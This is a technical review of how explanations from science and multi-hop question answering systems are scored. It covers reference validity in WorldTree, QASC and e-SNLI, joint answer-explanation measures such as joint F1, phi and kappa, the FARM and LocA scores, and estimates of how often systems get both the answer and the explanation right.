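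Yuan and colleagues found that the document or list of candidate quotes contained equivalent evidence outside the reference for 19.5% of the questions tested in one benchmark and 28% in the other. Giving credit for this evidence reversed 11% of the pairwise comparisons between 65 competitive systems. Claude, a language model, did the initial annotation. Two people re-annotated 60 questions and mostly confirmed its findings, but also found equivalent evidence it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

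Yuan and colleagues also found that 5.5% of the questions they checked in the first benchmark had wrong reference pages, for instance because an annotator had confused the printed page number with the page's position in the file.

### Are the references valid arguments?

A reference explanation can consist entirely of true and relevant facts and still fail to establish the answer. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) tested for this in WorldTree, QASC (science questions with two-fact explanations) and e-SNLI (in which crowdworkers explain in a sentence or so why one statement follows from another).

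To test an explanation, an annotator first rewrites the question and its correct answer as a conclusion, and uses the explanation and any background in the question as premises. The annotator then translates them into formal logic, which makes it harder to fill a gap in the reasoning without noticing. Finally, the annotator decides whether the premises entail the conclusion and gives the explanation one of five labels.

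One WorldTree question says that students are studying bean plants and asks which trait changes in the environment do *not* affect. The answer is seed type, and the reference explanation has six facts:

- A plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic.
- Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones.
- An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
- Plants are organisms.
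- Bean plants are plants.
- "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

This looks like a good explanation, but the third fact points in the wrong direction. For any characteristic c of an organism, it states:

c is acquired → the environment affects c

The argument needs the reverse:

the environment affects c → c is acquired

Without the reverse, the environment might affect inherited characteristics too. Valentino and colleagues were willing to read the fact charitably, as meaning that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. Even then a gap remains, because the question is about *changes* in the environment. The argument also needs this premise:

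a change in the environment affects c → the environment affects c

With the missing premise, the conclusion follows. Seed type is inherited, so it isn't acquired, so neither the environment nor changes in the environment affect it. Valentino and colleagues labelled this explanation "missing plausible premise". The scoring also penalizes adding the premise. If a system returned it along with all six facts, its precision would fall from 1.00 to 0.86.

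| Label (percentage of explanations) | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise is necessary | 12.24 | 17.65 | 31.37 |
| Valid, but some premises are unnecessary | 26.53 | 7.84 | 31.37 |
| Missing plausible premise | 38.78 | 21.57 | 17.65 |
| Logical error | 6.12 | 17.65 | 9.80 |
| No discernible argument | 16.33 | 35.29 | 9.80 |

By this standard, 61% of the WorldTree explanations are invalid, compared with 75% for QASC and 37% for e-SNLI. (The paper's text gives 62.74% for QASC, but the five labels in its table add up to the higher figure.)

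The 61% for WorldTree is less serious than it sounds, because most of those explanations are missing only a plausible premise, often one that a reader would supply without noticing. Counting them as acceptable leaves 22% with a logical error or no recognisable argument. But WorldTree explanations are meant to be detailed enough for a child of about five, who can't be expected to supply many missing premises.

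QASC has more serious faults. One question is which group of animals chordates belong to, and the reference answer is vertebrates. The explanation is that both have a closed circulatory system, but sharing a property doesn't make one group part of the other, and vertebrates are actually a subgroup of chordates. Valentino and colleagues suggest that the two-fact limit and the use of crowdworkers both contribute to QASC's results. WorldTree, which used trained annotators, has the fewest logical errors.

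These percentages are rough. The paper reports a sample of 100 explanations from each collection, but the figures fit 49 from WorldTree and 51 from each of the others. For example, 38.78% is 19 out of 49, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from about 26% to 53%. The two annotators also agreed on only 70% to 75% of the cases they both labeled. The sample still supports the broader conclusion that a valid argument is far from guaranteed in any of the three collections.

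Valentino and colleagues also looked for explanations that give no reason to prefer the correct answer over another plausible one. They found this weakness in 27% of the WorldTree sample and 49% of the QASC sample. The system's explanation in the earlier rock example has the same weakness.

#### Letting a program check the logic

Translating explanations into logic by hand is slow and takes specialists. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate the explanations and checked them with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows strictly from the premises. When a proof failed, the language model used the error to rewrite the explanation, and the process repeated up to ten times.

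With GPT-4, the prover accepted only 2% of the WorldTree explanations at first and 37% after rewriting. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) improved the translation and the feedback. Its best results, with DeepSeek-V3, were 7% at first and 73% after rewriting.

Many of the initial failures came from syntax errors in the translation, and annotators working by hand accepted 39%, so the 2% and 7% are not estimates of how many WorldTree explanations are valid. The 73% applies to the rewritten explanations, not the ones in WorldTree. A proof can also succeed with false premises, such as a fact mistranslated as "all animals are mammals", so the 2025 system separately checks for claims that are too broad.

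The method works less well as explanations get longer. The same 2025 system eventually found proofs for 95% of the e-SNLI explanations, which normally have one sentence, and 90% of the QASC explanations, which have two. WorldTree explanations have up to 16 sentences, and each additional sentence could introduce a translation error.

### Four remedies and the problem of length

The number of good explanations can grow quickly with length. If every fact in an explanation had exactly one equally good substitute, an explanation with two facts would have 4 valid versions, one with six facts would have 64, and one with 16 facts would have 65,536. Real facts are not so neatly interchangeable, but the calculation shows why a remedy that works for two facts may not work for six.

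*R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) collected three explanations for each of 4,588 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Each explanation is a list of short statements that link two things, such as a band and its singer. A program compares a system's explanation with all three and keeps the best match.

To test whether the extra references help, Inoue and colleagues had qualified crowdworkers write new explanations for 100 questions and scored them like a system's output. The average F1 was 69.0 with one reference, 73.2 with two and 75.6 with three, so the crowdworkers were still about 24 points short of a perfect score with three references. Some of the improvement came from the extra references covering more wordings, because the program compares spelling and would otherwise mark "is in" as different from "is located in". Scores for these linking phrases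 rose by 14.5 points, compared with 8 points for the names of the things they link.

Each reference cost 30 cents, so three per question is affordable when explanations are short. In R4C, 68% of explanations have only two steps. In the simple calculation above, three references would cover three of the four valid versions of a two-fact explanation, but fewer than 5% of the 64 valid versions of a six-fact one.

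*EduExplain*, a benchmark of textbook explanations, uses the same remedy. It provides 741 reference sets for 321 questions, none with more than three items. Ahmed, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out that keeping the best match gives higher scores to questions with more references, even when the system's explanations are equally good. They therefore average over all the references when they compare groups of questions.

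**Rated alternatives.** Annotators can also judge explanations that a program assembled, which is quicker than writing new ones. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019) gave each of the 9,980 questions in *QASC* one pair of facts, but noted that other pairs might also work. Jhamtani and Clark (2020) followed this up with eQASC, described in *Learning to Explain*. For each question, a search program proposed up to ten pairs of facts that shared words with the question and answer, and three crowdworkers judged whether each pair was a reasonable argument for the answer.

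Crowdworkers rated 98,780 pairs of facts and judged about 26% valid, or 2.6 per question. Some of the rejected pairs do support the answer, because the crowdworkers were supposed to reject a pair if one of its facts was enough by itself. Agreement between crowdworkers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37. "Valid" is also a weaker standard here than in the logical test, because a pair qualified if a person would reasonably draw the conclusion from it.

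For 24% of the questions, none of the ten candidates was valid. Every QASC question was designed to have at least one valid pair, so the search had missed it. Jhamtani and Clark left longer chains to future work. Those would be harder to search for. A shortlist of 29 facts contains 406 possible pairs but 475,020 possible sets of six, and ten candidates would be a tiny sample of those sets.

**Expert ratings of every likely fact.** Jansen and colleagues had teachers rate facts one at a time, so doubling the shortlist only doubles the work, however many ways the facts can be combined. Only this one of the four remedies has produced reusable judgements on a large scale for explanations of about six facts.

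But the ratings measure only relevance, not completeness, and they underestimate relevance. In the check of 50 questions, T5-UnifiedQA scored 0.53 based on the ratings and 0.82 from human judges. One reason is that a fact outside the shortlist counts as irrelevant by default, and the explanations had about two such facts each. The teachers also found it hard to judge a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation. For example, "Roots are part of a plant" is fairly pointless unless the explanation also includes a fact about roots and erosion.

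In manual grading, a person reads the whole explanation and can accept any valid version, so the number of alternatives doesn't matter. Longer explanations take more time to read and their gaps are harder to spot, but the work grows far more slowly than the number of possible combinations. Of the four methods, only manual grading directly measures whether a long explanation is complete.

However, these judgements can't be reused for a new system, because it produces new explanations. Small samples also can't distinguish between systems with similar scores. Reducing the margin of error on TFR-BERT's 0.72 from 12 points to 3 would take about 860 questions instead of 50, and an expert would have to read that many explanations for every system compared. Many researchers now use a language model to judge the explanations instead, but its judgements also need checking.

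## How can answers and explanations be scored together?

When a marker judges each answer and its explanation as right or wrong, each pair has four possible outcomes. Most measures of the link between answer and explanation correctness combine the counts of these outcomes in different ways.

### Two averages can hide the overlap

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a system gets 80 answers and 60 explanations right. If both are right on *a* questions, then only the answer is right on 80 − *a*, only the explanation is right on 60 − *a*, and neither is right on *a* − 40.

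| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | a | 80 − a | 80 |
| Answer wrong | 60 − a | a − 40 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

No count can be negative, so *a* must lie between 40 and 60. Four measures follow from it:

- **Joint accuracy** is the share of all questions with both right, a/100.
- **Conditional explanation accuracy** is the share of correctly answered questions whose explanation is also right, a/80.
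- **Answer accuracy given a correct explanation** is the reverse, a/60.
- **Answer-explanation agreement** is the share of questions with both right or both wrong, (2a − 40)/100.

The next table shows the two extremes and the independent case, in which a right answer makes a right explanation neither more nor less likely.

| | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 48 | 60 |
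| Only the answer right | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Only the explanation right | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Joint accuracy | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Conditional explanation accuracy | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Answer accuracy given a correct explanation | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement | 40% | 56% | 80% |

If a researcher reports only that 80% of answers and 60% of explanations are right on 100 questions, both could be right on anywhere from 40 to 60 of them. At 40, all 20 wrong answers have right explanations, but only half of the right answers do. At 60, every right explanation comes with a right answer.

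#### Allowing for chance

In the independent case, both parts are right on 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of questions and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%. Two unrelated programs, one choosing answers and the other choosing facts, would therefore both be right or both be wrong on 56% of questions. The conditional measures also need to be compared with the independent case, where 80% of the correctly explained answers are right. Because 80% of all answers are right, a correct explanation there tells the user nothing more about whether the answer is right.

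The chance level also depends on how accurate the system is. If it gets half of its answers and half of its explanations right, chance agreement is 50%, and 80% agreement is well above chance. If it gets 90% of each right, chance agreement is 82%, and 80% agreement is slightly below chance.

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used earlier for the science teachers' ratings, corrects for this. The phi coefficient does a similar job and is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. With p for answer accuracy, q for explanation accuracy and J for joint accuracy:

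chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

phi = (J − p × q) / √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Kappa and phi are both zero in the independent case. With the least overlap, kappa is −0.36 and phi is −0.41. With the most overlap, they are 0.55 and 0.61. Neither can reach 1 in this test, because with 80 right answers and only 60 right explanations, at least 20 right answers must have wrong explanations. A phi of 0.61 is the strongest link possible here, but a reader who saw only the coefficient would think it moderate.

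Conditional explanation accuracy can also rank a weaker system above a stronger one, because it leaves out the questions each system got wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one system answers 80 correctly and explains 60 of those correctly, while another answers only the 40 easiest correctly and explains 36 of those correctly. The second system has the higher conditional explanation accuracy, 90% against 75%, but its joint accuracy is 36%, compared with 60% for the first.

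### Joint scores on HotpotQA

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia that includes joint scoring of answers and explanations. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions also marked the sentences needed to answer them, called supporting facts. In the distractor setting, a system receives ten paragraphs, only two of which are needed, and has to return an answer and the supporting facts.

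Answers can be partly right, because the scorer compares them with the reference word by word. The joint score multiplies precision by precision and recall by recall for each question, and only then combines them:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

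One question is about a musician in Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the band's album "Apple" was due out, and asks which band he had played in earlier. The answer is "Malfunkshun", and five sentences are marked as supporting facts. Suppose a system answers "band Malfunkshun" and returns three of those five sentences and no others. Its answer has precision 0.5 and recall 1, and its supporting facts have precision 1 and recall 0.6. Joint precision is 0.5, joint recall is 0.6, and joint F1 is 0.55. The benchmark's joint F1 is the average over all questions.

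*Compiled Memory* (2026), which describes a way of improving a language model's instructions, uses the same name for a different formula, answer F1 times supporting-fact F1. In the Malfunkshun example that gives 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50 instead of 0.55, but in other cases the simpler formula gives the higher score. The paper also shows why tracking both parts matters. An early version of its method learned only from how the model derived its answers, and answer F1 went up while supporting-fact F1 went down.

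Joint exact match (EM) is the share of questions for which the answer and the set of supporting facts both match the reference exactly. Joint F1, by contrast, gives partial credit. The table shows four systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard for the distractor setting. The latest entry on that leaderboard is from August 2023. The chance column is answer EM times supporting-fact EM, and phi is calculated from the three EM scores.

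| System | Answer EM | Supporting-fact EM | Joint EM | Joint EM by chance | Phi | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (2018) | 45.6% | 20.3% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 0.08 | 40.2 |
| C2F Reader (2019) | 68.0% | 60.8% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 0.15 | 72.7 |
| RoBERTa-L Two-step (2021) | 67.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.00 | 52.5 |
| Beam Retrieval (2023) | 72.7% | 66.3% | 50.5% | 48.2% | 0.11 | 77.5 |

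C2F Reader and the RoBERTa system score almost the same on answers, but C2F Reader has a joint EM of 44.7%, while the RoBERTa system's is less than 1%. The RoBERTa system still gets a joint F1 of 52.5 because its supporting facts are often partly right.

Beam Retrieval was at the top of the leaderboard. *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2023) reports its EM and F1 scores separately for answers and supporting facts. Those two EM scores are consistent with a joint EM anywhere from 39% to 66%. The actual joint EM is only about two points higher than it would be if correct answers and correct supporting facts were independent. Beam Retrieval matched the supporting facts exactly for 70% of the questions it answered correctly, but also for 58% of those it got wrong.

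Joint EM rose more than fourfold from the baseline to Beam Retrieval, while phi hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from better answers and better supporting facts rather than from a closer link between them.

These values of phi may understate the true link, because under exact match one extra sentence makes a whole set of supporting facts wrong, and people often disagree about which sentences belong. Random marking errors from such disagreement pull phi towards zero. When Yang and colleagues scored crowdworkers against one another on 1,000 questions, joint F1 was 82.6 but joint EM was only 52.3%, even though they compared each person with the closest of several references.

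Newer results are hard to add to the table. *Bactrainus* (2025) reports an answer F1 of 89.0 and a joint F1 of 79.7, but these scores are on the public development set, while the leaderboard uses a hidden test set.

A joint score also can't show which part of a system has failed. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) translated HotpotQA so that a question and its paragraphs can each be in any of 24 languages. It tested answering separately by giving three models the correct evidence sentences. When none of the evidence was in the language of the question, the models' answer F1 was 10 to 16 points lower than when some of it was. The program that selected evidence sentences lost less than two points in the same comparison. A joint score would also have fallen, but it wouldn't have shown that most of the loss came from reading the evidence and very little from finding it.

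### Scoring the link without a reference

Joint F1 can reward an explanation that is no use to the user. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, discuss a HotpotQA question about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The system correctly answered 900,000 km². Its explanation was the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. The joint F1 is 0.5, even though a user can't check the answer without the sentence that gives the desert's area, which the system left out.

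A wrong answer can cause the opposite problem. An explanation that shows where the mistake came from would help the user reject the answer, but it gets no credit because the reference explains only the correct answer. Schuff and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that need no reference and compare a system's explanation with its own answer.

**FARM**, the fact-removal score, tests whether the answer changes when the system loses access to its stated evidence. A program removes up to k of the facts in the explanation, starting with those the system considered most relevant, and runs the system again. The share of questions whose answer changes is c_rel. The program then does the same with facts outside the explanation, which gives c_irr:

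FARM(k) = c_rel / (1 + c_irr)

Schuff and colleagues started from a system by Qi and colleagues. Removing up to four facts from its explanations changed 77.1% of the answers, and removing up to four other facts changed 16.4%, so FARM(4) is 0.771 / (1 + 0.164) = 0.66. The two shares are more informative than the ratio, because very different systems can get the same score. FARM is 0.5 if every answer changes no matter which facts are removed. It is also 0.5 if removing facts from the explanation changes half the answers and removing other facts changes none.

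**LocA**, the answer-location score, measures how often the answer appears in the explanation. I is the number of answers found inside the explanation, O is the number found elsewhere in the text, and A is the total:

LocA = I / (A + O)

For the same system, 67.5% of answers were inside and 11.6% outside, which gives 0.675 / 1.116 = 0.60. The two shares don't add up to 100% because some answers came from article titles, which never count as facts.

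Schuff and colleagues also tried two ways of tying answers more closely to explanations. Their Select & Forget system first chooses its facts, then hides the others from the part that answers the question. The other method, a coupling penalty, raises the training loss for any combination other than a right answer with the reference explanation. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| System | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA |
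|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 79.3 | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Select & Forget | 60.0 | 80.1 | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Coupling penalty | 63.6 | 75.6 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Both changes | 60.6 | 77.5 | 49.0 | 76.6 | 75.6 |

Joint F1 ranks the original system first and the system with both changes last, while FARM and LocA do the reverse.

#### Do the scores match what users need?

To test which ranking was more useful, Schuff and colleagues ran a study with 40 participants. Each person saw 25 questions with answers and explanations from one system, or with the reference versions, and judged whether each answer was correct. Compared with the original system, the share of correct judgements was 10.8% higher with the coupling penalty and 9.2% higher with Select & Forget. Participants also accepted 6.4% and 9.3% fewer wrong answers, respectively. The study did not include the system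 with both changes.

FARM(4) and LocA correctly ranked the three systems by how well they avoided wrongly accepted answers, while answer F1 ranked them in reverse. But FARM(4) and LocA did not match the ranking for correct judgements overall, where the coupling penalty did slightly better than Select & Forget.

Three systems are too few for a conclusive comparison. They can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated measures will rank them identically one time in six. Schuff and colleagues compared ten human measures with 19 automatic ones, so some perfect matches were bound to occur by chance.

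In a later, larger study, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones with 75 crowdworkers, five per system. Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. The correlations for joint F1 fell over successive years of submissions, and some became negative.

The artificial systems are especially useful because they isolate mismatches between answer and explanation. Participants rated usability from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct.

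| Artificial system | Joint F1 | LocA | Usability | Explanation helps to judge the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, right facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83.3 | 6.2 |
| Right answers, every sentence supplied | 0.12 | 1.00 | 85.8 | 5.6 |
| Right answers, random facts | 0.00 | 0.03 | 15.8 | 2.4 |
| Random answers, right facts | 0.02 | 0.12 | 20.8 | 5.4 |

LocA is easy to game. A system that returns every sentence it has seen, about 41 per question instead of 2.4, gets a nearly perfect score. Participants rated that system no less usable than the one that returned only the right facts, but with five raters per system, the 2.5-point difference is weak evidence.

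The last two rows have almost the same joint F1, but their explanations differ greatly in usefulness. Participants found the explanation fairly helpful for judging the answer when the facts were right and the answer was wrong, but not when the answer was right and the facts were random. A joint score hides this difference because it counts both cases as failures.

LocA was also inaccurate for one of the real systems, S2G-large, which scored only 0.12, no better than random answers, although its answer F1 was 0.80 and its supporting-fact F1 was 0.88. A system with F1 scores that high must usually include the answer in its explanation, so the scoring program probably caused the low LocA score. In this study, the program looked for the answer as an exact string and may have missed answers with slightly different formatting.

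### An agreement score called faithfulness

For science questions, Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Going Beyond Approximation*, used a version of answer-explanation agreement. They count an explanation as correct if at least one of the retrieved facts is in the WorldTree reference:

score = (right answers with at least one correct fact + wrong answers with no correct fact) / all questions

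They call this score faithfulness, and *A Differentiable Integer Linear Programming Solver for Explanation-Based Natural Language Inference* (2024) still reports it by that name. Thayaparan and colleagues take a high score to mean that the system's final answer reflects its underlying inference, but the formula can't establish that much, for several reasons.

Counting an explanation as correct if it contains at least one correct fact ignores completeness, since one correct fact out of six counts as much as all six. It also ignores relevance, because wrong facts don't lower the score once there is a correct one. A system that returned the entire collection of facts would have a "correct" explanation for every question, so its score would equal its answer accuracy. At 80% answer accuracy it would score 80%, which is also the chance level, so kappa would be zero.

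The standard can be too strict as well as too lenient. When asked what makes up most of an atom's mass, the system correctly chose protons and neutrons. To explain its answer, it offered one fact about atomic mass consisting of the number of protons and neutrons and another about precipitation falling from the sky. Thayaparan and colleagues count neither as part of the explanation, so the question lowers the agreement score even though the first fact is clearly related to the answer.

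The score also depends on base rates. The best system scored 74.5% for agreement, but the paper doesn't give the share of questions with at least one correct fact, which is needed to calculate chance agreement. Other figures in the paper set rough limits on that share. The system's top fact was correct for 63% of questions, and its top two included an average of 0.95 correct facts. If the score uses those two facts, between 63% and 95% of questions had at least one correct fact. With an answer accuracy of 73.5%, chance agreement would then be between 56% and 71%, and kappa between 0.42 and 0.11, so the link could be moderate or almost absent. These limits also assume that answer accuracy is the same on the test set, used for the answer score, and the development set, used for the explanation scores.

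A high kappa would still not show that the system used its facts, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose one program answers questions and a second, unconnected program retrieves facts. If each gets 90% right on the easy half of the questions and 30% right on the hard half, the two would agree on 70% of all questions, compared with a chance level of 52%, and kappa would be 0.38. To find out whether an answer depends on an explanation, a researcher has to change the explanation and see what happens to the answer.

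### Choosing and reporting a measure

| What someone wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often does a user get a right answer with a right explanation? | Joint accuracy |
| How many of the right answers have a right explanation? | Conditional explanation accuracy |
| Is an answer more likely to be right if its explanation is right? | Answer accuracy given a correct explanation, compared with overall answer accuracy |
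| Do right answers and right explanations tend to go together? | Kappa or phi |
| Does removing the stated facts change the answer? | The two shares behind FARM |
| Can the user find the answer in the explanation? | LocA, with the length of the explanation |

The four counts are the most useful thing a researcher can publish, because readers can calculate the first four measures from them. The counts mean little unless the report also states the criteria for a correct answer and a correct explanation, how many facts the system returned, and who or what did the marking. A report that uses partial credit should include its formula, since "joint F1" has at least two definitions.

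Schuff and colleagues advise against averaging several scores into one. In their 2022 study, they suggest grouping systems instead. A system belongs in the top group if any system that beats it on one score does worse than it on another. The next group is chosen the same way from the remaining systems.

An accurate system gives few wrong answers, so a researcher needs a large test to learn much about the explanations that come with them. In the independent case of the invented test, joint accuracy is 48%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The share of wrong answers with a right explanation is 60%, but that is only 12 out of 20 questions, so the margin of error is about 21 points.

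## How often do science question answering systems have both right?

Two studies of school science questions report enough data to estimate how often a system got both the answer and the explanation right. The estimates are about 24% of questions for a system from 2017 and about 52% for one first described in 2020, but the studies used different standards for a correct explanation. The research on this topic dates from 2017 to 2022, when explainable systems answered roughly 43% to 73% of the questions correctly, so it is a better guide to how answer accuracy and explanation quality are related than to what current models can do.

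### Justifications that people rated

The system in *Framing QA as Building and Ranking Intersentence Answer Justifications* (Jansen, Sharp and colleagues, 2017) had no reference explanations to learn from. It built each explanation (a "justification" in the paper) from one or two sentences taken from two study guides, a teacher's manual, a children's science dictionary, a set of flashcards and a simple online dictionary. For a question about which organism is a producer, the answer is grass. A good justification combines a sentence describing a producer as "usually a green plant" with another describing grass as a green, leafy plant.

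The system scored about 141 candidate justifications for each answer option and chose the option with the highest-scoring justification. Its training data showed which answers were right but not which justifications were good. Jansen and colleagues assumed that the best justification for the right answer should score higher than the best one for any wrong answer, and the system adjusted its scoring whenever that was not the case. When they averaged the scores of all the candidates instead of using only the best one, answer accuracy fell from 42.9% to 35.4%.

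Two of the authors then rated the top six justifications for the questions that the system had answered correctly. For a question about producers and consumers in a food chain, where the answer is that the consumer eats the producer for energy, the four ratings look like this:

- **Good:** a primary consumer eats producers, which are plants.
- **Half:** a food chain starts with a producer and ends with a decomposer.
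- **Topical:** a herbivore depends on plants for most of its food and energy.
- **Off-topic:** a plate that moves suddenly releases a great amount of energy.

Each question received the highest rating given to any of its six justifications. The baseline in the table is a search program that returned short passages without combining sentences from different places.

| Best rating among the six | Jansen and colleagues' system | Search baseline |
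|---|---|---|
| Good | 56.7% | 45.3% |
| Half | 20.7% | 34.9% |
| Topical | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| Off-topic | 8.2% | 7.9% |

The system answered 42.9% of the 1,000 questions correctly, and 56.7% of those answers had a good justification, so both were right on about 24% of all questions. For the baseline the figure is 40.2% × 45.3%, or about 18%. The two differ by less than three points in answer accuracy but by 11 points in the share of right answers with a good justification. (The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 44%, but that belongs to a combination of several models, and the ratings cover only one of them.)

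The 56.7% comes from a lenient measure, because a good justification in sixth place counts as much as one in first place. *Tell Me Why* (Sharp, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2017) used the same rating scale for a later system and reported that the top justification was good for 61% of questions, while at least one of the top five was good for 74%.

These percentages are only partly comparable with the 56.7%. Sharp and colleagues used eighth-grade questions and single-sentence justifications, and they rated 100 questions that both their system and a baseline had answered correctly. Those questions were probably easier than average, so multiplying 61% by the system's 53.3% answer accuracy would not give a sound estimate of joint accuracy.

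#### Good justifications that the system passed over

Jansen and colleagues also looked at 100 questions their system answered wrongly. For about 45% of them, the top six justifications for the *correct* answer included a good one, but the system scored a justification for another option higher. Sharp and colleagues saw the same thing in half of the 30 wrong answers they checked.

The gap between 57% and 45% is small. Combined with the answer accuracy, these shares imply a correlation (phi) of only about 0.11 between finding a good justification for the correct answer and choosing that answer. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because Jansen and colleagues favoured short questions when they picked the 100 wrong answers, and answers to short questions may be easier to justify. Of the questions they picked, 96% had a single sentence, compared with 62% of the full set.

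The kind of question made more difference. Some questions only require looking up a definition or a property, others require applying a simple rule, and the hardest require a model of how a process works. Jansen and colleagues write that, among the questions the system got wrong, 58% of the look-up questions had a good justification. In their table, however, 58% is the share of well-justified questions that were look-up questions. Reversing the calculation gives good justifications for about 67% of the look-up questions, 36% of the rule questions and 24% of the process questions.

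### Explanations built from past cases

The system that chose friction for the child on the ice is CB-ANLI (case-based abductive natural language inference). It treats questions with human-written explanations as past cases and adapts them to new questions in three steps.

**Retrieve.** For each hypothesis, the system finds the past questions whose wording is most similar.

**Reuse.** It scores each central fact by adding up the similarities of the retrieved questions that the fact helped to explain:

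reuse score = sum of the similarities of the past questions whose explanations contain the fact

Suppose the system retrieves three past questions with similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. A fact about gravity that explains the first two questions gets a score of 1.1, and a fact that explains only the third gets 0.3. The system combines this score with a measure of how closely the fact's wording matches the hypothesis.

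In the **revise** step, if a past explanation is about a falling apple and the new question is about a ball, the system looks for facts such as "a ball is a kind of object" to connect the new question to the general fact about gravity. It drops any central fact that it can't connect to the hypothesis and favors those that connect to a large share of the hypothesis's concepts. It then chooses the answer option whose best central facts have the highest total score.

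#### The four outcomes

The published results give the percentages of right and wrong answers whose central fact appears in the WorldTree reference explanation. The counts in the table are inferred whole numbers that fit all four percentages and a development set of 226 questions, the size Thayaparan and colleagues report for this version of the corpus.

| | Accurate central fact | Inaccurate central fact | Total |
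|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 117 (81.25%) | 27 (18.75%) | 144 |
| Answer wrong | 26 (31.71%) | 56 (68.29%) | 82 |
| Total | 143 | 83 | 226 |

The system got both the answer and the central fact right on 117 of the 226 questions, or 52%. The correlation between the two (phi) is about 0.49, much stronger than in the 2017 study. The answer was right 82% of the time when the central fact was accurate, and 33% of the time when it was not. Only 83 questions fall in the second group, so the margin of error on the 33% is about 10 points, and the system may have done little better on them than guessing among four options, which would give 25%.

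The result holds for more than one version of the system. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Explainable Natural Language Reasoning via Conceptual Unification*, Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas (2020) found an accurate central fact behind 78.7% of right answers and 32.9% of wrong ones. Those percentages fit counts of 111 right answers with an accurate central fact and 30 without, and 28 wrong answers with one and 57 without, which give a phi coefficient of 0.46.

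Part of this link comes from how the scoring works. WorldTree contains explanations only for correct answers, but the system explains whichever answer it chose. If it wrongly chooses gravity in a question about friction, its facts will probably be about gravity, and the reference explanation will probably not contain them. A wrong answer therefore makes a mismatch more likely, however well the system reasoned. When Jansen and colleagues checked wrong answers, they avoided this by looking at justifications for the correct option, which may be one reason the link they found is so much weaker.

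#### If some of the mismatches were good explanations

Some of the 27 right answers scored as having an inaccurate central fact probably had good explanations that the annotators didn't write. When asked what causes a change in the speed of a moving object, for example, the system correctly chose force. Its central fact was that a force acting continually in an object's direction of motion can make the object speed up. This supports the answer, but it isn't in the reference, so the scorer counted it as wrong.

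Suppose that 9 of the 27 were valid alternatives like this one. The share of right answers with a correct explanation would then rise from 81.25% to 87.5%:

(117 + 9) / 144 = 126 / 144 = 87.5%

Phi would rise to 0.57 if the marker re-examined only the right answers. But references can also omit relevant facts for questions that the system got wrong. If a third of the 56 mismatches on those questions (about 19) also deserved credit, 55% of the wrong answers would have an accurate central fact and phi would fall to 0.37. Correcting the references could therefore make the explanations look better and their link to correct answers look weaker. Nobody has published a re-rating of these 83 mismatches, so the 9 and the 19 are only illustrations.

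#### One accurate fact is not a full explanation

Accuracy here is judged on a single fact. The earlier version of the paper also gives precision and recall for all the facts in the system's explanations, and recall was low even when the answer was right.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 67.7% | 31.6% |
| Answer wrong | 30.9% | 12.0% |

On questions it answered correctly, the system found less than a third of the reference facts on average. If an explanation had to include every necessary fact to count as right, far fewer than 52% of questions would have had both right. The paper also reports an F1 of 49.6 for the correctly answered questions, but that is the arithmetic mean of precision (67.7) and recall (31.6). F1 is normally the harmonic mean, which would be about 43.

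#### What the past cases contribute

Answer accuracy and explanation accuracy both peaked when the system retrieved 20 past cases. Too few cases give little evidence about which facts are useful, while retrieving more than 20 presumably brings in less similar questions.

In the earlier version of the paper, Valentino and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, which allows a more detailed comparison. The counts are again inferred from percentages of 226 questions.

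| What the system used to score facts | Right answers | Accurate central facts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 101 (44.7%) | 82 (36.3%) |
| Shared concepts and similar wording | 137 (60.6%) | 126 (55.8%) |
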